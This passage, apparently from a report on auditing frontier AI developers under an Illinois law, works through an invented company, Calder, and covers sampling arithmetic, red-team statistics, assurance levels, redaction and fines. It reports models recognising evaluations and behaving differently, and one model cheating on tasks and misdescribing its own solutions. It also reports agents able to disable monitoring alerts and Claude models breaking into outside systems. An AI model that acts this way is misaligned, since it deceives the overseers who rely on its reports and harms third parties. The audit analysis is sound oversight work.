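The auditor next picks a single release and follows it from the first request to the point where customers can use the model, looking at the same documents and software that Calder's staff used. Financial auditors call this a walkthrough. At each step, the auditor asks the person responsible what the procedure requires and what happens in cases that do not fit it. Suppose an engineer copies the model's version number by hand from the risk assessment into the deployment software, a step that Calder's written procedure does not mention. A copying error could send customers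 a model that the committee never reviewed.

A control can fail because it is poorly designed or because people do not follow it, and the auditor tests for both. Calder's override is poorly designed if nobody has defined an emergency and nobody reviews each use afterwards, because staff could follow its rules exactly and still release a dangerous model. The rule that the committee must meet before a release is well designed, but staff broke it once in ten releases. Calder would fix the override by rewriting its rules, and the late review by enforcing the existing rule.

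To find out whether a control works in practice, an auditor can ask staff about it, watch them use it, read the records it leaves, or repeat it independently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest, and does not accept asking alone as sufficient. Records can also mislead, especially signatures. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019) warns that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. Auditors should look instead at what the reviewers questioned and how they settled it.

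The strongest test of a safety committee would be to repeat its review. The auditor could give an independent specialist the papers for three of Calder's releases and compare the specialist's questions with the committee's minutes. If the specialist at once asks about a missing test that no member mentioned, the auditor has good reason to doubt the committee's work. This takes days of an expert's time, so the auditor would do it only for the riskiest releases.

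### Interviews, and a prototype from Carnegie Mellon

The auditor should interview the product manager, the two executives and the committee's secretary one at a time, before showing any of them the override log. People who hear each other's answers tend to settle on one account, and a junior employee will rarely contradict an executive who is in the room. Where the accounts differ, the auditor knows which records to ask for next.

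Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built their prototype for assessing AI systems largely around interviews. Its responsibility matrix and interview questions cover six groups, from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, and the stages from the initial case for building the system to monitoring after launch. Assessors use a rubric to grade each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the procedure and once for the result. The report template gives the whole system one of four ratings, including one for cases where the assessors had too little access to judge.

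For the trial, the researchers interviewed four people about the company's document-tagging tool and seven about the public agency's housing system. A leader at the company said the tool was built because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user of the housing system wanted to know how it affected the people it served but had no way to find out. An auditor who read only the source code would have missed all of this. The interviews also showed how quickly knowledge disappears. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system, and one participant struggled to recall the early stages.

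However, the researchers collected no data, performance results or internal documents from either system, so their trial rested on the kind of evidence that financial auditors consider weakest. They also applied the instruments themselves and did not compare them with another method. One of the six outside experts thought the framework suited general-purpose AI less well. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it. An Illinois auditor could use the interview questions with some confidence, but the trial does not show that the method would catch a company giving false answers.

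### Comparing the documents with the logs

Meeting minutes and interview answers come from people with an interest in the result, so the auditor compares both with records that software creates automatically. The auditor's choice of which source to start from matters. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, explains that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, they start from shipping documents and look for the matching invoices.

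Calder's computing logs serve the same purpose as shipping documents. The auditor uses them to list all models that used a significant amount of processing power and every account that sent requests to each one, then looks for each model in the committee's papers. For example, the auditor might find that 900 accounts used an internal model that appears in no minutes. An auditor who started with the minutes would not have found that model.

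Logs are harder to falsify than meeting minutes, but the company still controls them. The auditor should find out who can edit or delete entries, and compare the logs with a record from outside the company, such as a cloud supplier's bills. If Calder cannot produce a record, the auditor should normally count that case as a deviation, as the PCAOB advises for items that cannot be tested. Otherwise a company could improve its result by discarding records that show noncompliance.

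### How many cases are enough?

*Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, from Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, lists three ways to select evidence: examine everything, choose particular items, or draw a sample. At Calder, the auditor checks all ten releases and reads every use of the override, because a single misuse could matter. But if Calder's staff reviewed 40,000 suspicious accounts during the year, the auditor would need a sample to test whether they met the commitment in its framework to review accounts within 24 hours.

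If a proportion *p* of the reviews were late, the chance that one random review was on time is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random reviews were all on time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that a failure rate of *p* would produce a clean result no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, this gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59 reviews. If all 59 were on time, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 40,000 were late.

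| Failure rate to rule out | Random cases needed, with no failures | Failures still possible per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Just under 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | Just under 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Just under 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Just under 100 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | Just under 10 |

For small rates, the required sample is about 3 divided by *p*, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. A perfect score therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.57%.

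The auditor must also fix the sample size in advance. Suppose one of the 59 reviews turns out to be late. An auditor who had planned to allow one failure would have needed 93 cases. Drawing another 34 now, and passing the company if they are all on time, would give a company with a true failure rate of 5% two chances to pass, raising its chance of passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the formula to audit software that detects AI-written text, requires a fixed sample for this reason.

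Whether 5% is an acceptable rate depends on the harm. A few late account reviews may be tolerable. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. A developer that answered a billion requests a day could pass the strictest test in the table and still have almost 10,000 failures daily.

### Rare failures and determined attackers

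The formula assumes that the auditor draws cases at random, that the cases are independent of one another, and that they resemble those the system will handle in use. A random sample of account reviews can meet these conditions, but tests of a model's safeguards usually cannot.

Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one is likely to refuse the others. Kaur gives a rough correction. If prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the auditor divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. The 2,995 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% then provide only as much evidence as about 880 independent prompts.

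The prompts may also come from the wrong population. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This evidence is limited because the queries came from ordinary users, while the tests imitate attackers. Still, a larger sample can't make up for prompts drawn from the wrong population. If a model fails on every dangerous request in a language that the test leaves out, a million safe responses in English will not reveal it.

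Attackers cause the most trouble for tests that use random prompts, because they search for a prompt that works, then reuse and share it. GPT-5.3-Codex's failure rate on random prompts would have been almost useless for predicting how long Britain's AI Security Institute would need to break the model's cyber safeguards.

Auditors can hire testers to search for failures as attackers do, but must count the results differently from those of fixed prompts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial, and a second trial requires a different person to start again. One good trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break the model, the odds that it is unsafe fall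 by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of fixed prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, an ordinary test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as far.

An auditor can estimate how good a testing team is by first having it test a model known to have the flaw. If the team cannot break this deliberately weakened model, its failure to break the real one offers little reassurance. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

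*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for auditors to follow up hunches while keeping their statistics valid. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each test, bets that the model will fall short of its target on some chosen type of input. If the model meets the target on every type, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the cases and whenever they stop. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a weakness. The researchers sometimes reached a conclusion in as few as 20 tests.

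The method is much better at showing that a model fails than at showing that it passes. Zhou and colleagues show that a clean result certifies the model only if the auditor's search would eventually have found any weakness that existed. The guarantee also covers only types of input that make up at least a certain share of use, so a single unusual attack could fall outside it.

Auditors can also extrapolate from a small set of test prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, then uses the riskiest ones to predict how risky the worst prompts in a larger set would be. In 86% of misuse cases, forecasts from 900 prompts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk at 90,000. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) found that such forecasts were too low for all eleven language models tested on real toxic prompts.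 Forecasts can be badly wrong if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that users later supply. A reassuring forecast is therefore a poor reason to stop investigating, though an alarming one is a good reason to look further.

### When a good test score does not show compliance

The auditor also reruns some of the company's own evaluations, starting with those that a release decision depended on. This can expose scoring mistakes and unfavourable results that the company left out. If Calder promised only to run a certain test before release, it kept that promise if it ran the test honestly. If it promised that its safeguards would work, the auditor must also ask whether the test could have shown that they did not.

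**The test may measure the wrong thing.** Kaur examined eight test sets, all cited as evidence of safety. One measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Even a relevant test may show only that a model has learned to refuse familiar wording. The auditor can have specialists reword and translate the requests to see whether the model still refuses, but they can't try every wording.

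The version of a model that auditors test may differ from the one in use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the two match, including their configuration. Calder's auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the model files and safeguard settings, then send some of the test prompts through an ordinary customer account. This check is valid only until the next update, which is one argument for continuous monitoring.

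**The company may have prepared for the test.** Even if it hasn't cheated, its model may have seen the answers, because answers to well-known tests spread online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes answers leaking into academic papers and blog posts, where a model with web access can find them. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. Auditors can write private questions, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on them. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive material that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the test. Canary data would catch carelessness more reliably than fraud, because a company determined to cheat could remove it before training.

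**A model may recognise a test and behave differently.** *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied internally distinguish test prompts from real ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in this respect within a few months.

Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Hsu and Arnesen, at OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was right and substantially worsened them if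 it was wrong. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that one sentence calling a task a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. An auditor therefore cannot correct for test awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

Developers do not always report enough for outsiders to judge how evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour had changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined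 to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

The most practical countermeasure is to run the same test with and without the clues that reveal it is a test, and to report the difference. Auditors can also build tests from real tasks and compare the results with logs of actual use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Logs are a good check on common behaviour, but they contain few genuine attempts to build a weapon, and users' privacy limits who may read them. An auditor with white-box access can also adjust the model's internal workings. In one experiment, researchers did this to a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. It is less certain that this works as well on a model that developed the habit without being deliberately trained to.

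### AI tools as audit assistants

An AI model can read far more logs than a team of people can. It could search a year of messages for mentions of the override, group similar incidents, or draft hundreds of variations on a test prompt. Brundage and colleagues favour automating audit procedures where others can inspect the automation. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see. This is riskier because the auditor could not compare the summary with the original, so at least one cleared specialist should read a sample of the originals.

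Before relying on a tool, the auditor can hide known breaches among the records and count how many the tool finds. Afterwards, the auditor can apply the sampling formula to the records the tool cleared. If the tool clears 100,000 records and people find no breaches in a random sample of 299, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the cleared records contain a breach. Almost 1,000 of them still could, so people should read every record that could matter on its own, such as an override.

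Human reviewers also make mistakes. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice read the model's explanations and at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its own solutions. A reviewer who trusted the model's account would have wrongly overruled the grader.

This is a particular danger if the auditor uses the audited company's own model. That model shares blind spots with the system under audit, and the company could see the auditor's questions or change the model partway through. The model might also detect that it is being used in an audit and respond differently. Developers already use models to grade their internal safety tests, which is a sensible way to find problems early. An outside auditor should treat those grades as the company's claims and reread a random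 sample of the transcripts behind them.

Much of the work needs no AI, because a short script can compare the committee's dates with the release logs. For the rest, the auditor can run another developer's model on a machine the company cannot reach, or use two unrelated models and have people read every case where the models disagree. Different developers train on much of the same public text, so their models may still make the same mistakes. If only Calder's model can handle the material, the auditor should say so in the report and confirm every important finding by other means.

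### Letting the company correct the facts

Before finishing, the auditor shows the company the draft findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend set points in the audit at which a company may correct errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor records the responses and, where appropriate, includes them in the final audit record. If the two sides still disagree, they can go to arbitration, as long as this does not delay the rest of the audit.

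A correction should come with evidence that the auditor can test, and the auditor should check when any document that first appears at this stage was created. Suppose the draft says that Calder broke its framework by giving 900 accounts access to an internal model without a review. Calder replies that 760 of those accounts belonged to AI agents. The auditor checks this against personnel records and finds that only 140 employees had access, fewer than the 200 that would have required a review. The auditor must withdraw the finding, but can still report that 760 agents were using a model the committee had never reviewed, and that Calder's framework did not count them.

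## Reaching a conclusion, reporting it and acting on it

After Calder has corrected the draft, the auditor must decide what the findings amount to. The invented developer's file for the year contains four:

- The Safety Committee reviewed nine of ten releases on time. It reviewed the other, a coding update that Calder had already found to be below every danger threshold, three days late.
- Two executives misused the emergency override to release that update.
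- All 59 account reviews in the auditor's sample took place within 24 hours.
- 140 employees and 760 AI agents used an internal model that the committee had never reviewed, which Calder's framework allowed.

### Four possible conclusions

Financial auditors choose among four kinds of opinion, and AI auditors can adapt these. The choice depends on whether a problem is material and, if so, whether it is pervasive, meaning that it undermines the whole subject of the audit. At Calder, one changed fact could change the auditor's conclusion.

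| Conclusion | Facts that would lead to it | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | The findings as they stand | There was no material deviation, though the report still describes the late review and the override |
| Compliant with exceptions | Calder assessed the coding update two days after releasing it | Calder broke the review duty once in a way that matters, but met its other duties |
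| Not compliant | Executives used the override to release five of the ten models before anyone had assessed them | The review procedure did not control releases |
| Unable to conclude | Calder withheld its deployment and override logs | The auditor does not know whether the procedure worked |

The 760 agents do not affect the conclusion in any row, because Calder's framework does not count them. They may still be the auditor's most important finding. Financial auditors can add a paragraph that draws attention to a matter without changing their opinion, and Calder's auditor should add one about the agents.

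A company with something to hide may be tempted to seek a verdict of "unable to conclude", because it sounds better than "not compliant". Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite international and American accounting standards, but under those standards an auditor who lacks evidence generally qualifies or withholds the opinion, without assuming the worst. The stricter rule makes sense when a company deliberately refuses access, but it would be unfair if a computer failure had destroyed the logs.

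The Illinois General Assembly requires the report to describe whether the developer substantially complied, but does not specify what an auditor who cannot tell should report. An auditor in that position should say so plainly and name the missing evidence.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors could both call Calder compliant after doing very different amounts of work. In other fields, auditors indicate how much work they did by giving either limited or reasonable assurance.

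For limited assurance, an auditor mainly asks questions, reads documents and looks for anything odd. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that Calder had failed to comply. For reasonable assurance, which means a high degree of confidence but not certainty, the auditor tests the controls and the records behind them, and states positively that Calder complied in all material respects.

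A limited-assurance auditor might read the committee's minutes, find ten approvals and never compare their dates with the deployment logs. An auditor who checked three of the ten releases at random would still miss the one approved late 70% of the time. Neither would have done anything wrong, provided their report made clear how little they had tested.

The Illinois act does not specify a level of assurance. "Audit" usually implies reasonable assurance, and under their professional standards, American accountants cannot give limited assurance on whether a company obeyed a law. But those standards do not bind a specialist evaluator who is not an accountant. The state should specify the level before 2028. Otherwise, developers could compare two reports that use the same words for very different work.

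### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system; a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable |
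| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices; months | Some access to models' internals; samples of training logs; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does; several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
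| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware; continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers did not foresee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. The top two levels also depend on techniques that barely exist at the scale of a frontier company. One is compute accounting, which compares a company's processing power with its stated uses of that power to reveal any large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-resourced company will cheat if it can, or for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

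Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that have come within three months of the state of the art during the past year. AAL-2 now looks feasible because METR's access at Anthropic includes much of what it requires, though the narrower pilots at OpenAI show that a company may offer less access than is feasible. AAL-3 would require changes in both technology and funding, since someone other than the auditee would have to pay the auditor.

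Illinois does not use this scale, but its audit fits AAL-2 better than AAL-1. At AAL-1, auditors examine the company's procedures only as they apply to one system, while an Illinois auditor must reach a conclusion about the company's compliance across all its frontier models. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-2 conclusion: confirmation that a company followed its release procedure. This is close to what the auditor at Calder has been trying to establish.

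AAL-2 still falls short of reasonable assurance in one respect, because auditors at the two lower AALs are unlikely to catch deliberate deception, whereas financial auditors plan their work to detect material misstatements caused by fraud as well as by error.

### Could a reader mistake AAL-1 for a clean bill of health?

An audit's conclusion can very easily lose its qualifications when it is reported. In an example of a typical AAL-1 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing through the developer's programming interface (API) produced no evidence that the system gives dependable help with new kinds of cyberattack. A press officer could turn this into "independent audit finds no evidence of cyber risk" without inventing anything.

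The original sentence could be true of a dangerous company. The company might have a riskier model that only its staff or one large customer can use. It might have given the audited model a new tool the week after the audit. The model might be harmless in a chat window but harmful as part of an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Thieves might be able to copy the model's weights even though the customer interface is secure. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole company from the part the auditor examined.

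Some invented numbers show how little a clean AAL-1 result might mean. Suppose that one in five developers has a serious hidden failing. An AAL-1 audit would find 30% of such failings and an AAL-2 audit 70%, with no false alarms at either level. After a clean AAL-1 audit, the chance that the developer has a failing is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 0.149

The audit has reduced the estimated chance of non-compliance from 20% to 15%, so a reader who took it to show compliance would be wrong about one time in seven. A clean AAL-2 audit would reduce the estimate to 7%.

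The numbering may add to the confusion, because "Level 1" is the top grade in some systems, such as the one for American trauma centres. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. Calling it a review would be safer, as would requiring any advertisement that mentions it to say in the same sentence what the reviewer did not examine.

### What a useful report contains, and who reads it

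Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them and recommended fixes. The scope should list what the auditor left out and why, because a lack of time and a refusal by the company call for different responses. The reasoning should be detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps.

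Calder's board needs the full report because two executives bypassed the committee and the board may be the only body that can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues propose that senior executives, and in some cases regulators, also receive the full text, while other employees could read a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest that it was fair.

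Illinois requires no such attestation. The developer must publish a high-level summary along with the redacted report, and most people will probably read only the summary. The act's ban on misleading statements gives some protection, but an accurate summary can still put the worst finding in its last line. Requiring the auditor to sign the summary would take almost no extra work.

Redaction can do more damage. Suppose the full report says that 760 AI agents used an unreleased model that had advanced hacking ability and that the committee had never reviewed. Calder removes the number of agents because it would reveal how much computing power the company has. It also removes the description of the model, citing trade secrets, and the reference to hacking, citing security. The public then learns only that something was used without the committee's review, which sounds like a minor paperwork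 lapse. Calder could defend each cut separately under the Illinois act. It would have to describe and justify the cuts, but readers still would not know that together they had removed the main finding.

The remedy for sensitive details in a report is to describe them less precisely. For example, "Several hundred AI agents used a potentially dangerous model without review" reveals no secret worth protecting. A company should never be able to redact the conclusion, the number of material deviations or how serious the auditor considered them. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redaction to arbitration.

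Developers have resisted giving up control of publication. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, negotiations with evaluators included editorial restrictions until October 2026. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

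### When a finding expires

The finding that Calder's committee reviewed nine of ten releases on time that year will always be true. But a finding that its safeguards block most hacking requests may be false by the following week, because it applies only to a particular model with particular filters, tools and instructions. Changing any of these can change how the whole system behaves.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which such findings carry explicit conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or go back for review when those conditions no longer hold. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to trigger a lapse or review. For Calder, sensible triggers would include a new model, the removal of a safeguard, a new tool that lets a model act on other computers, and a sharp rise in the number of agents using an internal model.

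How quickly an auditor could notice a fault depends on the schedule of checks. Calder releases a model about every five weeks. If a control breaks at a random moment, the average wait until the next check is half the interval between checks.

| Approach | What it suits | Average wait at Calder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | Governance, safety culture, security procedures | Six months, plus the time to write the report | Says little about the current model |
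| Review triggered by an event | Releases, large training runs, serious incidents | About two and a half weeks, if every release triggers one | Expensive, and the company may call a change minor |
| Continuous monitoring | Settings, filters, use by agents | Minutes or hours | Detects only what someone programmed it to measure |

Even at the lowest AAL-1 price of $300,000, reviewing all ten releases would cost $3 million a year. A company could instead have its internal auditors do the frequent checks and have the outside auditor test their work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists annual, semi-annual or quarterly, rapid ad hoc and continuous audits among the options. Calder might supplement the annual outside audit that Illinois requires with two voluntary measures: an outside review of its one or two riskiest releases and an automatic alert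 whenever a model goes into use without a committee decision.

A recent incident shows what an annual audit could miss. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude models in a set of evaluations that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. An auditor who read the test instructions in May would have seen nothing wrong, but an alert for outgoing internet traffic could have revealed the fault at once.

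But AI agents may interfere with the alerts. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A monitor should therefore run on a system that the agents cannot change, and the auditor should regularly trigger a harmless alert to check that alerts still arrive. More frequent checks also do little good if the tests are out of date. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

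### What the regulator does with the report

The Illinois act requires officials to review reports of critical safety incidents but not audit reports, so they could file audit reports without reviewing them. A lack of money need not prevent review, because large developers must pay the state's costs of administering the act, and the emergency management agency could use those fees to hire people who understand the reports.

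A regulator who received Calder's report might handle it in four steps:

1. Triage. An official sorts the findings by whether the danger is continuing. The late review is over, but the 760 agents may still be running, so they come first. A refusal of access would also go to the top of the pile.
2. Questions. The regulator asks who gave the agents access, what they can do and whether anyone has assessed the model since, and tells Calder to preserve the logs.
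3. A correction plan. Calder agrees to count agents towards its limit, define an emergency and have someone outside the release team examine every override. Each repair has an owner and a deadline, and the auditor tests it afterwards.
4. A penalty, if Calder broke the law seriously enough or fails to carry out the plan.

State law leaves the steps between reporting and enforcement largely unspecified. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that states require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. The Illinois act gives officials no express power to order a correction plan, so the Attorney General would have to obtain one in a settlement.

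Penalties also depend more on the wording of a company's framework than on the danger. Calder broke its framework by reviewing a harmless update late, so the Attorney General could seek a fine, though probably a small one because the amount depends on severity. The regulator can respond to the 760 agents by pressing for a better framework, but it cannot fine Calder over them because Calder made no promise that covered them.

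### Do the fines deter?

A company that cares only about money will skip a safeguard if the saving is greater than the expected fine:

*S* > *p* × *F*

Here *S* is the saving, *p* is the chance that the company has to pay, and *F* is the fine. Suppose Calder's revenue is just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and skipping a promised set of safety tests would save it $5 million in staff time, computing and delay. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, or about 17 and a half hours of revenue, and $3 million for a later one, or just over two days of revenue.

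| Chance of paying | Expected first fine | Expected later fine | Fine needed to cancel a $5 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $50 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $800,000 | $2.4 million | $6.25 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $5 million |

If an audit raised the chance of paying the fine from 10% to 80%, the expected fine would be eight times as large. Skipping the tests would still be profitable, even if detection were certain and the developer were fined the higher maximum. The fines would deter larger developers even less, because the Illinois maximums do not rise with revenue. By comparison, the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $500 million, 3% is $15 million.

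The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations, which the act does not explain. If Calder skipped the tests for all ten releases, a court might see one continuing violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. If it counted each release separately, the maximum would be $1 million plus nine times $3 million, or $28 million. A fine of $28 million would deter a company that saved $5 million in total, but not one that saved $5 million on each release.

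### Lawsuits, insurers and customers

The Illinois act preserves people's rights to sue under other laws. Someone injured by Calder's model could use the audit report to show that the company knew about a weakness. Other laws can also give a state stronger remedies. The California Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI and, Boone reports, to make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

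Taking back profits makes the sanction grow with the saving. If a court took Calder's $5 million and fined it $1 million, skipping the tests would not be worthwhile if the chance of having to pay exceeded five-sixths. An audit could make so high a chance realistic, but it is hard to imagine a regulator achieving it from published documents alone.

Customers could have a larger effect than any fine. If a bad report cost Calder 1% of its revenue, it would lose another $5 million a year. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help businesses choose between developers, particularly businesses without their own AI safety experts. They also want governments to require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, and to specify the level of assurance, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation. OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes a similar condition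 on government purchases, but Khan warns in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) that it depends on prerequisites the proposal does not spell out. A government would struggle to buy only from audited developers until there are enough competent auditors.

Insurers could charge less for a well-audited system or refuse to cover one that failed its audit. Some are instead excluding AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, so that companies know whether they are covered. They think insurance is better suited to ordinary risks from using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

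None of these pressures affects every developer. Some companies sell nothing to governments, and Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a company that does not prioritise selling to businesses or releasing models at all. Reputational pressure also depends on outsiders understanding the public report, so a company that redacts the report's main finding weakens the market's response as well as the regulator's.

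### Do audit reports become roadmaps for prosecutors?

An auditor who does the job well will date each breach, name the people responsible and explain which records prove it. Those findings would be very useful to a prosecutor. The objection to such detailed reporting is that companies will respond by writing less down, sending sensitive discussions through lawyers and coaching staff to volunteer nothing.

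California's lawsuit gives this worry some support. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Brinsa argues that a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies could likewise turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence under consumer-protection law. An independent auditor's signed finding would be more damaging than a company's own statements.

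But silence would not have protected OpenAI, because the attack had an outside victim, and the California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI also cites its technical and independent reports in its defence. A company that investigates and publishes may have a better case than one that waits for the state to uncover the facts.

Fear of prosecution matters more when outsiders would not otherwise learn of a failure. Anthropic reached two of the organisations that Claude models had broken into, and neither had noticed. Anthropic itself had found the break-ins only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its own transcripts. If the competitor had kept quiet to avoid a lawsuit, Anthropic might still not know. A company that discloses a hidden failure therefore gives other developers a benefit that it does not itself receive.

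Mandatory audits reduce the problem because a company cannot avoid a bad finding by not looking. Illinois's public-records exemption also helps, although it might not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy of the report. A state could also promise lower penalties for breaches that a company finds, reports and repairs promptly. Under a comparable rule in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI version should also exclude deliberate breaches, so Calder could get a lower penalty by reporting the unreviewed agents, but not by reporting an override that two executives knew was improper.

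### Should an audit bring legal protection?

Some proposals go further and would protect audited developers from claims by people their models harm. California dropped such a presumption from SB 813. The case for protection is reasonable. Courts have not settled how much care a frontier developer must take, and a company that follows recognised practice has a fair interest in knowing it has done enough. Protection would also give developers a reason to volunteer for audits.

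Protection from liability could be worth far more to a developer than the audit costs. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. If a $300,000 audit removed that liability, the developer would expect to gain $9.7 million even if the auditor found nothing useful. It would then have less reason to prevent the harm. Victims would bear the losses, particularly if the law also shielded the auditor from liability.

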